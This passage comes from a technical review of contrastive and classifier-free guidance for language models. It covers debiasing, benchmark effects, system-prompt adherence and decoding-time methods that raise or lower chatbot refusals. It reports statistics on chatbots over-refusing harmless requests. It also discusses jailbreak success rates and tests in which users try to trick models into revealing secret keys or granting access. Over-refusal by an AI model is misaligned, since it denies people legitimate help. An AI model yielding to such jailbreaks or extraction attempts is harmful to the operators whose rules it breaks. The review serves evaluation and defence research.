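Pei and colleagues think that stronger settings corrupt the model's predictions. Overcorrection offers a simpler explanation, at least for part of the rise. With only two outcomes to choose from, each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of "she" by the same factor, and nothing in the formula stops the push at 50%. The results for single occupations at α = −1 already show this:

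| Occupation | Female pronoun, no guidance | Instruction not to stereotype | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | 15.1% | 12.8% | 18.1% |
| Construction worker | 22.6% | 9.9% | 46.0% |
| Mechanic | 27.6% | 11.0% | 51.4% |
| Writer | 29.5% | 31.3% | 27.0% |
| Salesperson | 47.6% | 23.2% | 68.1% |
| Supervisor | 55.9% | 40.7% | 68.2% |
| Hairdresser | 69.9% | 63.9% | 75.0% |
| Nurse | 80.5% | 77.2% | 80.8% |

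Guidance brings "mechanic" almost exactly to 50%. Raising α by another unit would take it to roughly 75%, if the odds for the whole occupation keep changing as they do for a single sentence. Guidance unbalances "salesperson", which was nearly balanced before, and barely changes "CEO". A strength high enough to balance "CEO" would push "mechanic" far past 50%.

Bias fell for 25 of the 40 occupations, rose for 14 and stayed the same for one. PREADD raised the probability of a female pronoun for 33 of them, including eight of the ten where the unguided model already preferred one. It therefore mostly shifted pronouns toward "she" instead of pushing each occupation away from its own stereotype. Average bias still fell because most occupations had started with a female-pronoun probability well below 50%.

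The instruction not to stereotype had the opposite effect, lowering the probability of a female pronoun for 35 occupations and raising average bias from 0.201 to 0.254. For this model, mentioning gender stereotypes seems to make "he" more likely, whether the sentence affirms or denies them. Subtracting the sentence subtracts this shift toward "he", which is only loosely related to stereotyping. The average alone doesn't show this, since a fall from 0.201 to 0.157 looks like a fairer model.

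### How much the wording matters

Pei and colleagues warn that results may depend on the exact wording and that finding the best description may take some manual work. Their repeat of the experiments on another model, GPT-J-6B, supports this. On toxic prompts, the written description lowered toxicity more than the toxic example sentence did on OPT-6.7B, but less on GPT-J, where the description lowered it from 0.301 to 0.269 and the example lowered it to 0.240. Plain instructions also did not always fail. On GPT-J, the instruction not to stereotype reduced gender bias from 0.252 to 0.219, though PREADD reduced it further, to 0.146.

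Schick and colleagues tried replacing their full descriptions with keywords such as "rude" and "racist". With keywords at λ = 100, 22% of continuations still showed unwanted traits. The full descriptions reduced this to 21% at λ = 50, with slightly lower perplexity.

A description can also fit the task badly. Another test measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. For this test, Schick and colleagues used a description of text that discriminates by sexual orientation. All three models they tried then preferred the stereotyped sentence more often, with the rate rising from 68% to 77% in the worst case, where 50% would be neutral. They suspect that the description fitted many pairs poorly because both sentences were discriminatory. In one pair, for example, the first sentence says you can't trust gay men and the second says you can't trust straight men.

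If the effect comes from the meaning of the prefix, reversing that meaning should reverse the effect, and a gibberish prefix should have no effect. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) proposed both checks in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, for instance replacing "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" with "polite, respectful, or reasonable", or with random letters. Using self-debiasing as their case study, they concluded that good results from debiasing methods don't necessarily come from the mechanism behind them. Any prefix makes some words likelier, and the subtraction then suppresses those words. On a toxic prompt, any change that moves the text away from the prompt may lower the toxicity score. Pei and colleagues did not run these checks on PREADD, though both would be easy to run.

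In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast two sets of instructions to a chatbot. They rewrote the instructions for a test of checkable requirements, such as length limits, in five equivalent ways. Accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without contrast, and from 65.0% to 68.6% with contrast at strength 2, where 1 is ordinary prompting. Contrast narrowed the differences between wordings, but the best and worst wordings swapped places, so an operator can't choose a description by testing it as an ordinary prompt.

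### Models trained to follow instructions

OPT-6.7B, GPT-J and the three models in Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison date from 2023 or earlier, and all are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse requests. A chatbot that declines to continue a toxic prompt leaves much less toxicity to subtract. Partly for this reason, detoxification research still mostly uses models without safety training, as *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) does. That paper also reruns every older method it compares because Perspective API's scores change over time, so newer work cannot use PREADD's 2023 scores as a baseline.

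Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of PREADD's toxicity test on an instruction-tuned model. The closest work is *Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same formula mainly to Llama-2-7B-chat. It recommends a strength between −3 and 5 on PREADD's scale, and shows examples outside that range with run-together words and stray foreign phrases. This range is wider than Pei and colleagues' limit of 2.5 in either direction, but He and colleagues used a sampling setting that favours likely tokens, which makes nonsense less likely, and they measured coherence only up to a strength of 2.

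Newer models also show a peak followed by a decline as guidance strength increases. All five instruction-tuned models in Dong and colleagues' study met more of the checkable requirements at strength 2 than at strength 3, and four of them did worse at strength 3 than with ordinary prompting. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports something similar for activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state instead of to its logits. In one test, a Qwen model's expressed values shifted about half as much at strength 5 as at strength 3, and its coherence collapsed at strength 5.

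Pushing away from a description also seems to work less well than pushing toward one. He and colleagues gave the chat model the sentence "I am weak in STEM" and subtracted its effect, hoping for an answer pitched at an expert, but they got an ordinary textbook explanation. They suspect that a description has many opposites (an average student, someone good at art, someone keen on science) and that subtraction produces a blend of them.

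Instruction-tuned models can also fail by becoming evasive, which a base model can hardly do. He and colleagues guided models *toward* a statement that all people deserve equal treatment. On questions that don't contain enough information to answer, accuracy rose and bias mostly fell. But the right answer to such questions is "can't answer", so a model that has only become more evasive also scores better. On another test, in which a model links words with social groups, the chat model refused more often as the guidance strength increased. *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same evasion with ordinary debiasing prompts and no contrast, so guidance may be amplifying a tendency that instruction tuning already produced.

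Strong guidance can also bring out associations that the description doesn't contain. When He and colleagues amplified the sentence "I am a black person interested in science" to strength 4 and asked about Newton's second law, the model illustrated force and acceleration with a police officer running to stop the user. At strength 1, where the sentence was in the prompt but not amplified, the model gave an ordinary physics explanation.

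## Classifier-free guidance for language models and system prompts

PREADD mostly pushes text away from a description. Sanchez and colleagues used the same formula to push text toward the user's existing prompt. They ran the first broad test of classifier-free guidance (CFG) on ordinary language models, covering short questions, maths, code, translation and a chatbot.

### Gains and losses on short answers

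For the baseline prediction, they removed all of the prompt except its last token. They ran 15 models from three families on nine standard tests at γ = 1.5, where 1 is ordinary prompting. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models on six of the tests, without and with guidance.

| Test | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.2 → 62.5 | 70.4 → 80.6 | 73.6 → 81.3 | 79.1 → 84.0 |
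| SciQ | 76.1 → 82.4 | 87.7 → 91.9 | 66.3 → 75.4 | 95.1 → 96.6 |
| HellaSwag | 50.9 → 52.4 | 67.3 → 69.6 | 73.0 → 76.9 | 84.1 → 86.3 |
| BoolQ | 61.8 → 62.6 | 67.6 → 67.8 | 73.1 → 71.8 | 84.8 → 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | 14.7 → 15.2 | 33.4 → 32.1 | 56.0 → 52.7 | 73.3 → 71.8 |
| WinoGrande | 58.3 → 55.6 | 65.0 → 63.4 | 67.1 → 65.5 | 77.4 → 76.1 |

Classifier-free guidance improved all 15 models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B overtook Google's PaLM, which had scored 77.9% with 540 billion parameters. But all 15 models got worse, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, on WinoGrande, a test of choosing which of two people or things a blank in a sentence refers to.

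Sanchez and colleagues describe the gains as consistent except on WinoGrande and one set of science questions, and they don't know why these differ. In their figures, all four LLaMA models also lost accuracy with guidance on TriviaQA (general knowledge) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). On TriviaQA, guidance helped every model that scored below 12% without it and hurt every model that scored above 20%.

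The translation tests, scored by overlap with a human translation, show a similar pattern. Bloom-3B improved from 14.2 to 15.8 at γ = 1.1 when the prompt contained no example. With one example, its score fell from 29.8 without guidance to 28.5 with it. A model that already makes good use of its prompt seems to have less room to improve and more correct answers that guidance could make wrong, although the LAMBADA results show that strong models can improve too.

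Guidance runs the model twice per token, so an operator could use the same computation to run a model twice the size. Sanchez and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two options on five of the nine tests. Guidance did better on two of the others, and the larger model did better on the remaining two. They conclude that a guided model generally does as well as one twice as large, but failing to detect a difference among 15 models is weak evidence that there is none.

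### Well-formed answers that are wrong

WizardLM-30B and Guanaco-65B worked through maths problems from GSM8K and AQuA, writing out their reasoning and then giving an answer, which a program extracted. Without guidance, some responses contained no answer that the program could read. On both sets of problems, a little guidance made such responses rarer and accuracy rose. At higher strengths, unreadable answers stayed rare but accuracy fell. An operator who checked only the format of the answers would have missed this drop in accuracy.

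The likely reason is that both runs of the model contain the reasoning written so far, but only one contains the prompt. The prompt includes worked examples with a fixed layout, so the difference between the runs strongly reflects layout. The next number in a calculation depends mostly on the preceding steps, which both runs share, so any difference that guidance multiplies at that point has little to do with arithmetic. Sanchez and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to the reasoning steps as well as the prompt, but did not test this.

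In their code experiments, guidance also improved the form of the output but not its correctness. They asked a small model, CodeGen-350M, for a function that returns a picture of a red square as an array of numbers. At γ = 2, the number of attempts that returned an array rose from 289 to 546 out of 1,600. But on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks with automatic tests, the same guidance strength lowered the model's success rate from 11.0% to 8.6%.

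The study's best-known result, a 75% human preference for a guided chatbot, also concerns only part of what makes a reply good. Sanchez and colleagues randomly combined 25 system prompts, such as an instruction to write a sad response, with 46 user requests. The chatbot, GPT4All-J, answered each combination twice, once without guidance and once with guidance at a strength chosen at random from 1 to 6. Guidance used the chatbot's default system prompt as its baseline. In a blind comparison, 71 people cast 611 votes on which reply better followed the system prompt and which better followed the user's request.

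At γ = 3, the guided reply won 75% of the time on the system prompt and 52% on the user's request. From γ = 4, guided replies became less relevant to the request. Each of the six guidance strengths received only about 100 votes, so the 75% has a margin of error of around 8 points. The study didn't ask voters whether the replies were accurate or which one they preferred overall.

### Fewer tokens to choose from

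Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. On 32,902 prompts, guidance lowered the average entropy of Falcon-7B's predictions from 5.4 to 4.7. This is equivalent to choosing among about 40% fewer equally likely tokens if entropy is measured in bits, or about 50% fewer if it is measured in nats.

The guided model and the version of Falcon trained to follow instructions had similar entropy but favoured largely different tokens. Sanchez and colleagues had expected guidance to imitate that training. Guidance also differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens a model's predictions without changing how it ranks the tokens. Guided and unguided predictions shared only about half of the tokens that made up the top 90% of the probability.

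Lower entropy makes answers less varied, which matters when a user can try many and keep the best. The table shows how often CodeGen-350M, sampled at a low temperature, solved a HumanEval task in one attempt and in at least one of 100 attempts.

| γ | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2.0 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

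Mild guidance slightly raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt but lowered the share solved within 100 attempts. Many hard tasks that the unguided model solved occasionally were never solved with guidance. At the highest temperature tested, guidance at γ = 1.1 lowered the 100-attempt rate from 29.4% to 22.5%, but at the middle temperature it raised the rate slightly.

### Guiding tokens and guiding whole texts

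Sanchez and colleagues define a target distribution over complete texts, using PREADD's formula with whole texts in place of tokens and γ in place of α. They then apply the formula to one token at a time and treat the product of the results as the same distribution. The two differ because the program rescales the probabilities to add up to 1 at every token, dividing by a number that depends on the text so far. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes the same gap for temperature. Lowering the temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas sharpening the distribution over complete texts rescales them only once, at the end.

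In an invented example, a model writes two-word texts, the prompt asks for enthusiasm, and γ is 2. With or without the prompt, the model starts with "It" and "How" equally often. The prompt makes no difference after "It", but after "How" it raises the probability of "exciting" from 50% to 90%.

| Text | Without prompt | With prompt | Whole-text target | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It began" | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
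| "It ended" | 25% | 25% | 19% | 25% |
| "How exciting" | 25% | 45% | 61% | 49% |
| "How dull" | 25% | 5% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Token-by-token guidance doesn't change the first word's probabilities, because they are the same in both predictions. The whole-text target starts with "How" 62% of the time, because "How" can lead to a word that the prompt makes much more likely. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) proves, for a similar contrastive method, that exact sampling needs a "future correction", an extra factor for each token that accounts for everything that could follow it. In the example, the factor is 1.64 for "How" and 1 for "It". Computing it exactly requires considering every possible continuation, and omitting it is harmless only at the last token.

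The missing factor may matter little in practice. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) tested a whole-text correction, which takes more compute, on a related decoder that also rescales at every token. On 62 programming problems, 41 of the corrected programs were identical to the uncorrected ones, 15 differed only in details such as variable names, and the other six used the same logic. But that decoder is not CFG, and the missing factor grows with γ, so it could matter more under strong guidance. An operator can't use the formula to predict how common a kind of reply will be at a given γ, and has to generate samples and count.

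### Obeying system prompts

Operators use system prompts to set rules that should hold whatever the user writes. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 such rules in each. To make models follow them more reliably, they contrasted predictions made with and without the system prompt, and applied a plausibility cut-off of α = 0.1. They used five tests:

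- **Handwritten requests:** 239 requests that either fit or conflict with a realistic system prompt.
- **Distractors:** 504 conversations filled with examples of an unrelated task, such as translation.
- **S-RULES:** rules such as revealing a secret key to only one named user, which other users try to get around.
- **TensorTrust:** attacks from an online game in which players try to trick a model into granting access, along with checks that the correct code still works.
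- **S-IFEval:** checkable requirements, such as including at least 12 placeholders, which appear only in the system prompt.

The next table gives the pass rates of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in percent. For S-RULES, Mu and colleagues also tried a baseline that removed only the rules, and the table reports the better of the two results.

| γ | Handwritten | Distractors | S-RULES | TensorTrust | S-IFEval |
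|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 62.3 | 55.4 | 66.6 |
| 1.1 | 50.2 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| 1.3 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 63.4 | 59.0 | 75.3 |
| 1.5 | 54.4 | 78.2 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 75.5 |
| 1.7 | 57.7 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 59.9 | 77.0 |
| 2.0 | 55.6 | 76.8 | 63.3 | 61.0 | 75.1 |

Guidance clearly helped with distractors and S-IFEval, where the 95% confidence intervals at the best strengths do not overlap with those at γ = 1. The gains on handwritten requests and TensorTrust were smaller, and their intervals overlap. S-RULES barely changed. Performance did not collapse as it did with PREADD, but the sweep stopped at γ = 2 and included the cut-off. Mu and colleagues found that the cut-off itself brought only modest gains.

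The paper's summary table makes guidance look better than the sweep does. For each test, it reports the score at the best γ, chosen on the same cases used to compute that score. It also compares the guided S-RULES score of 64.0% with an unguided score of 54.9% from a separate run. The unguided score within the sweep was 62.3%, so the gain was 1.7 points instead of 9.1. For handwritten requests, using the unguided score from the separate run raises the gain from 5.8 points to 10.4.

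Mu and colleagues then trained the same model further, on about 151,000 example conversations and about 30,000 pairs of better and worse replies. They repeated the sweep on the result:

| γ | Handwritten | Distractors | S-RULES | TensorTrust | S-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 66.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 77.8 | 84.0 |
| 1.1 | 66.5 | 82.9 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 83.4 |
| 1.3 | 68.2 | 80.8 | 86.5 | 79.3 | 84.5 |
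| 1.5 | 66.1 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 78.8 | 85.1 |
| 1.7 | 67.4 | 82.7 | 85.7 | 79.2 | 83.8 |
| 2.0 | 66.1 | 83.9 | 86.1 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

No guidance strength improved any score by more than 2.6 points, and chance could explain all the gains. The retrained model without guidance beat the original model's best guided score on every test, by about 21 points on S-RULES. Operators who can retrain a model therefore have little reason to add guidance for this purpose. Those who can't could use guidance, which did better on all five tests than asking the model to check and edit its own reply.

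Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance may amplify the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts. The results fit this suggestion, since the largest gains came where the model had lost track of an instruction that nobody was disputing. Guidance added much less where a user was trying to defeat the rules, as in S-RULES and TensorTrust. It would have little to amplify in those cases if the model has only a weak tendency to put the operator's rules above an attacker's message.

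The published results don't show whether guidance made the models less helpful or worsened their general knowledge. S-RULES and TensorTrust each combine resistance to attacks with helpfulness to legitimate users, and Mu and colleagues report only the averages for guided models, so guidance might have made the model turn away more people who had the right code. They also tested the general knowledge of their trained models but not of the guided ones.

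### Guidance in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over many steps, adopted guidance from image generators. *A Survey on Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of how diffusion models generate output. As in image generators, guidance involves a trade-off between quality and variety. In *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), as guidance strength increased above 1, quality rose and then fell, while variety decreased. Reducing the strength during generation raised peak quality slightly, but did not improve quality at every level of variety.

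He, Rojas and Tao (2025), in *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, work out what guidance does when the model's predictions are perfect. For a single token, it samples exactly from the intended distribution. But that distribution suppresses tokens that the wanted class shares with other classes. Compared with a token found only in the wanted class, a shared token has its weight multiplied by

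(share of the token's occurrences that come from the wanted class)^w

where w = 0 is ordinary prompting. If a token is equally common in two equally common classes, the share is one half, so at w = 2 the token keeps a quarter of its weight. As w grows, everything the classes have in common disappears, even though it fits the request. One step of an ordinary language model follows the same arithmetic. With two tokens, guidance no longer samples from the intended distribution, as in the two-word example above.

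Studies disagree about when to apply guidance. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) finds that strong guidance harms quality early in generation, when most of the sequence is still blank, and improves it late. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite, with most of the benefit coming early. They started each text with guidance, switched it off at various points and checked whether the result still met the requirement in the prompt. In 12 of their 13 kinds of task, the typical safe point for switching off came between 16% and 42% of the way through, often with more than half of the text still blank.

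A difference in method may explain the conflict. In the 2025 paper, existing forms of guidance could make the model fill in blanks too quickly at the start, which the proposed method corrects. Zhou and colleagues used 64 steps for 64 tokens, so guidance could not speed up the filling. The studies also differed in what they measured. One measured whether the text met a requirement and the other measured how well it read, and a text can meet a requirement and still read badly.

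Switching off guidance at the right moment lowered success by less than 3 percentage points, if at all, on each of the 13 kinds of task that Zhou and colleagues tested. They kept guidance on to the end for prompts with no safe point to switch it off. When the requirement was a positive or negative tone, success rose from 66.6% to 70.8%, so late guidance had been doing harm. On 905 prompts with a safe point, perplexity fell from 123 to 85, while success hardly changed (83% to 82%).

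Finding the right moment is harder because it varies more between prompts of the same task type than between task types. A predictor based on the model's confidence during generation worked on familiar task types but did no better than chance on new ones.

The baseline can also become unsuitable partway through generation. According to *Adaptive Classifier-Free Guidance via Dynamic Low-Confidence Masking* (2025), developers commonly compute the unprompted prediction from a fixed input, such as a fully blank sequence. As the text fills in, the model becomes more certain about some words than others. A fixed baseline does not reflect this, so the guidance may point in the wrong direction.

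### Why few deployed language models use it

Published evidence on how widely CFG is used comes mostly from researchers' remarks rather than surveys of operators. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* reports that models that answer questions about images usually run without CFG because it doesn't improve them reliably. CFG also doubles the computation, which is another obstacle. Sanchez and colleagues write that interest in controlling text this way largely faded once models learned to follow instructions, because a user can ask for "very happy text".

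Instruction-tuned models also lack a natural baseline, because chatbots always need a prompt, while image generators are trained to work without one. The 2026 paper tried several substitutes and got the best results by adding an instruction to give a wrong answer. It used the resulting contrast only during training, to decide which tokens in a response should get the most credit, and generated the responses without guidance.

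## Contrast used to raise or lower refusals

Operators can use the contrast between two system prompts to make a chatbot refuse more or less readily. A chatbot can go wrong by answering a harmful request or by over-refusing, which means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A typical example of such a harmless request is "How can I kill a Python process?", which only asks how to stop a program. XSTest, a widely used set of test questions, tests for both errors with 250 harmless questions of this kind and 200 harmful counterparts.

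An operator needs three measurements to judge a method that changes refusals: how many harmful requests the model answers, how many harmless ones it refuses, and how good its ordinary replies are. The papers that introduced the first methods each left out at least one of these.

### Making refusals likelier

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the model once with Llama 2's default system prompt, which asks for helpful and safe answers. They run it again with a "reverse" prompt, which describes a dishonest assistant that must obey every command and ignore moral and legal limits. ROSE then computes

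guided = logits with normal prompt − α × logits with reverse prompt

ROSE always picks the token with the highest score, so only the ranking of tokens matters. At α = 0.5, its usual setting for written answers, the ranking is the same as for guidance at strength 2 with a negative prompt as the baseline. Above α = 1, the likeliest token gets the lowest score wherever the predictions from the two prompts agree. Zhong and colleagues found that performance had dropped at α = 1.1.

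The next table shows the percentage of replies to harmful questions that ChatGPT judged safe, without and with ROSE.

| Test | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-13B |
|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 69.0 → 76.5 | 71.5 → 85.0 |
| HarmfulQA | 66.7 → 75.5 | 60.3 → 74.3 |
| XSTest, harmful questions | 76.5 → 88.0 | 74.5 → 85.5 |

General ability did not decline in these tests. Alpaca-7B's score rose from 47.7% to 47.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its win rate rose from 37% to 43% on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. But Zhong and colleagues do not report scores for XSTest's harmless questions, so the model may have given safer replies partly by refusing more harmless requests.

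Some of the benefit also depends little on what the reverse prompt means. On CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible answers, ROSE raised Alpaca-7B's accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. Replacing the reverse prompt with nonsense about an acrobatic, pineapple-scented juggler still raised it to 71.7%, about four fifths of the gain. On a second multiple-choice test, the juggler prompt brought no gain. Morabito and colleagues proposed this kind of check for debiasing methods.

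SafeDecoding, from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, replaces the reverse prompt with a second model. They ask the original model 36 harmful questions, keep the replies that refuse, and train a copy of the model on them, which takes about a minute. During generation, they combine the two models' probabilities:

guided = original + 3 × (safety-tuned − original)

The formula applies only to the first two tokens of a reply, and only to tokens that both models rank highly, to exclude implausible ones. The original model generates the rest of the reply alone. Two tokens are often enough because a model that opens with "Sure" usually goes on to comply.

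A strength of 3 can produce a refusal even when both models are more likely to answer. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "Sorry" 5%, and the safety-tuned copy gives them 60% and 35%. The guided score is then 0 for "Sure" and 0.95 for "Sorry".

Xu and colleagues tested the defence against six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On Vicuna-7B, the attacks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defence and at most 9% of the time with it. The model's score on MT-Bench, which rates replies to general requests out of 10, fell only from 6.70 to 6.63. On Llama 2, whose safety training was already strong, the score fell from 6.38 to 6.07. The safety-tuned copy alone scored 3.46 in the Vicuna tests because it often refused harmless requests. Mixing it in for two tokens avoided most of that drop, but the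 paper doesn't test harmless questions that look harmful, where over-refusal is most likely.

The attack success rates also make the replies look safer than they were. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the reply contained a phrase such as "I cannot", even if the model then complied. They call this rare, but report it in 31 of 250 replies, or 12%. On the Guanaco model, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4's rating of how harmful the replies were fell only from 4.3 to 2.5, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful).

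### Making refusals rarer

Self-contrastive decoding (Self-CD), from Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, pushes the other way. It compares the model's predictions with and without a system prompt that stresses safety, and removes more than the whole difference:

guided = with safety prompt − 2.5 × (with safety prompt − without)

A multiplier of 1 would give the prediction without the safety prompt. A multiplier of 2.5 gives the same formula as PREADD with α = −1.5 and the safety prompt as the description to avoid.

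The tests covered eight chat models, including three sizes of Llama 2, on XSTest's harmless questions and on OKTest, a set of 300 harmless questions that contain alarming words. These are the average refusal rates:

| | XSTest | OKTest |
|---|---|---|
| With safety prompt | 37.2% | 29.6% |
| Without safety prompt | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Self-CD | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Deleting the safety prompt accounts for more than half of the improvement on both tests, and costs nothing.

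Llama 2 7B's refusals on XSTest fell from 38% to 10% as the multiplier rose from 1 to 2.5, but rose again to 17% at 3. The other three models in this sweep showed the same reversal. Shi and colleagues don't explain it. Garbled replies are a likely cause, since a later study found that a similar method without a plausibility cut-off produced nonsense that an automatic judge often counted as refusal.

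Guided replies to two sets of harmful prompts were nearly as harmless as unguided ones. The paper does not report how often the model answered harmful requests, or any measure of general ability.

### Why a fixed push trades one error for the other

Suppose a safety prompt multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request. Guidance raises that factor to a power, so it still multiplies all the odds equally. If the model was more likely to refuse a particular harmless question than a particular harmful one, it still will be, at any guidance strength and in either direction. Contrast can better separate harmful requests from harmless ones only if the prompt affects the harmful ones more.

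Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests that the contrast between prompts often reflects alarming words as well as harmful intent. They asked Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B to classify sentences as safe or unsafe, and traced how much a word such as "kill" influenced the answer. The word had about the same influence in harmless and harmful sentences, and a safety prompt increased that influence.

*AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retested ROSE and Self-CD on newer models. Each cell gives three figures, in order: the share of jailbreak attempts blocked, averaged over seven attacks; the share of harmless XSTest and OKTest questions answered; and the win rate against the unguided model on AlpacaEval, where 50% means equal quality.

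| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45%, 94%, 50% | 41%, 95%, 50% | 30%, 86%, 50% |
| ROSE | 80%, 90%, 3% | 45%, 97%, 1% | 51%, 82%, 2% |
| Self-CD | 55%, 94%, 2% | 38%, 96%, 1% | 32%, 85%, 2% |

(The paper prints an average of 38% for the undefended Llama, but its results for the seven attacks average 45%.)

On Llama and Gemma, ROSE blocked many more attacks, but the share of harmless questions answered fell by about 4 points. On Qwen, it had little effect on either measure. Self-CD's only purpose is to change the answers to harmless questions, but it hardly changed them.

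The win rates are the worst result, and they contradict the gains on AlpacaEval in the original ROSE paper. A win rate of 2% means that the judge almost always preferred the unguided model, but the guided replies weren't necessarily useless, since they could lose that often by being only slightly worse each time. Neither ROSE nor Self-CD uses a plausibility cut-off, which may partly explain the low win rates.

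In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the trade-off more cleanly. They extracted a contrast that represents refusal and either added it to or subtracted it from every request, keeping everything else the same. Each cell gives the share of harmless requests refused, then the share of harmful requests refused, each averaged over three test sets. The last row is their method, adaptive contrastive decoding (AdaCD), which chooses between adding and subtracting.

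| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 32.6%, 99.3% | 41.2%, 99.7% | 14.8%, 99.4% |
| Always add | 56.6%, 99.6% | 56.2%, 99.9% | 31.3%, 100% |
| Always subtract | 10.0%, 95.4% | 28.1%, 98.4% | 6.4%, 98.7% |
| Self-CD | 19.9%, 91.5% | 36.5%, 94.5% | 8.7%, 93.4% |
| AdaCD | 16.6%, 99.1% | 33.0%, 99.9% | 7.9%, 99.7% |

Always adding the contrast raised scores on harmful requests by at most 0.6 points, since the models had almost no room to improve there, and lowered them on harmless requests by 15 to 24 points. Always subtracting it reduced over-refusal the most, but increased the share of harmful requests that Llama failed to refuse from 0.7% to 4.6%. Self-CD did even worse on harmful requests, and it lowered GPT-4's average rating of ordinary replies from 4.43 to 3.88 out of 5.

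### Choosing the direction for each request

AdaCD varies the push with the case at hand, as Dynamic Negative Guidance does for images. Its contrast comes from running the model with and without the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!" Subtracting one set of logits from the other and converting the result to probabilities gives a refusal pattern, which is high for tokens such as "Sorry". The guided prediction is then

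guided = prediction under the refusing prompt ± 4.5 × refusal pattern

The program adds the pattern if the ordinary run meets two conditions, and subtracts it otherwise:

- **Agreement:** the refusing run's favourite token must rank high enough in the ordinary run. At the published threshold, it has to rank first.
- **Confidence:** the ordinary run must give its favourite token at least 90% of the probability that the refusing run gives to its own.

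AdaCD checks whether the model's next token is the same as it would be if the model were told to refuse, and whether the model has nearly the same confidence in it. It runs this check on only the first 10 tokens, so it adds 2% to 5% to the running time, whereas Self-CD doubles it.

The confidence condition matters because models often begin wrong and right refusals with the same word. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Qwen3 began its refusal with "I", but gave that token a probability of only 61%. When Qi and colleagues removed the condition, Llama refused 65% of the harmless requests in the OR-Bench test set, compared with 31% for the full method and 67% with no contrast.

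On average over the three models, AdaCD lowered the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 points and left the rate for harmful ones almost unchanged. The rating of ordinary replies rose slightly, from 4.43 to 4.49. AdaCD depends on a plausibility cut-off, which excludes tokens with less than 1% of the top token's probability. Without the cut-off, one reply to a question about killing time at the airport was "Airort delays K". An automatic judge counted 58% of Llama's replies to harmless requests as refusals in this setting, and Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell to 86%.

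Gemma still refused 63% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, down from 79%. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 98.9% to 97.3%.

### Models that see images

For a model that accepts pictures, the same words can be safe or dangerous depending on the scene. A question about practising a golf swing is fine on a lawn but not in a crowded office. SafeCoDe, the method of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, makes the model pay more attention to the scene. It runs the model on the real picture and on a copy blurred by random noise, and computes

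guided = logits with real picture − 0.3 × logits with noisy picture

SafeCoDe then uses a separate judge, GPT-4o in the main tests, to label the case safe or unsafe based on the question, the picture and a caption. It raises the logits of a fixed list of refusal words if the label is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". It does this only for the first five tokens.

Two examples show which tokens the picture affects. The first picture shows an ordinary pill bottle, and the second shows someone mixing dangerous chemicals. The table gives each token's probability with the noisy picture and then with the real one.

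| Position | Token | Pill bottle | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I" | 19% → 18% | 18% → 20% |
| 1 | "sure" | – | 16% → 9% |
| 2 | "am" | 17% → 16% | 17% → 18% |
| 3 | "sorry" | 14% → 5% | 11% → 22% |
| 3 | "sure" | 11% → 21% | – |
| 4 | "let" | 9% → 15% | – |
| 4 | "cannot" | – | 9% → 19% |

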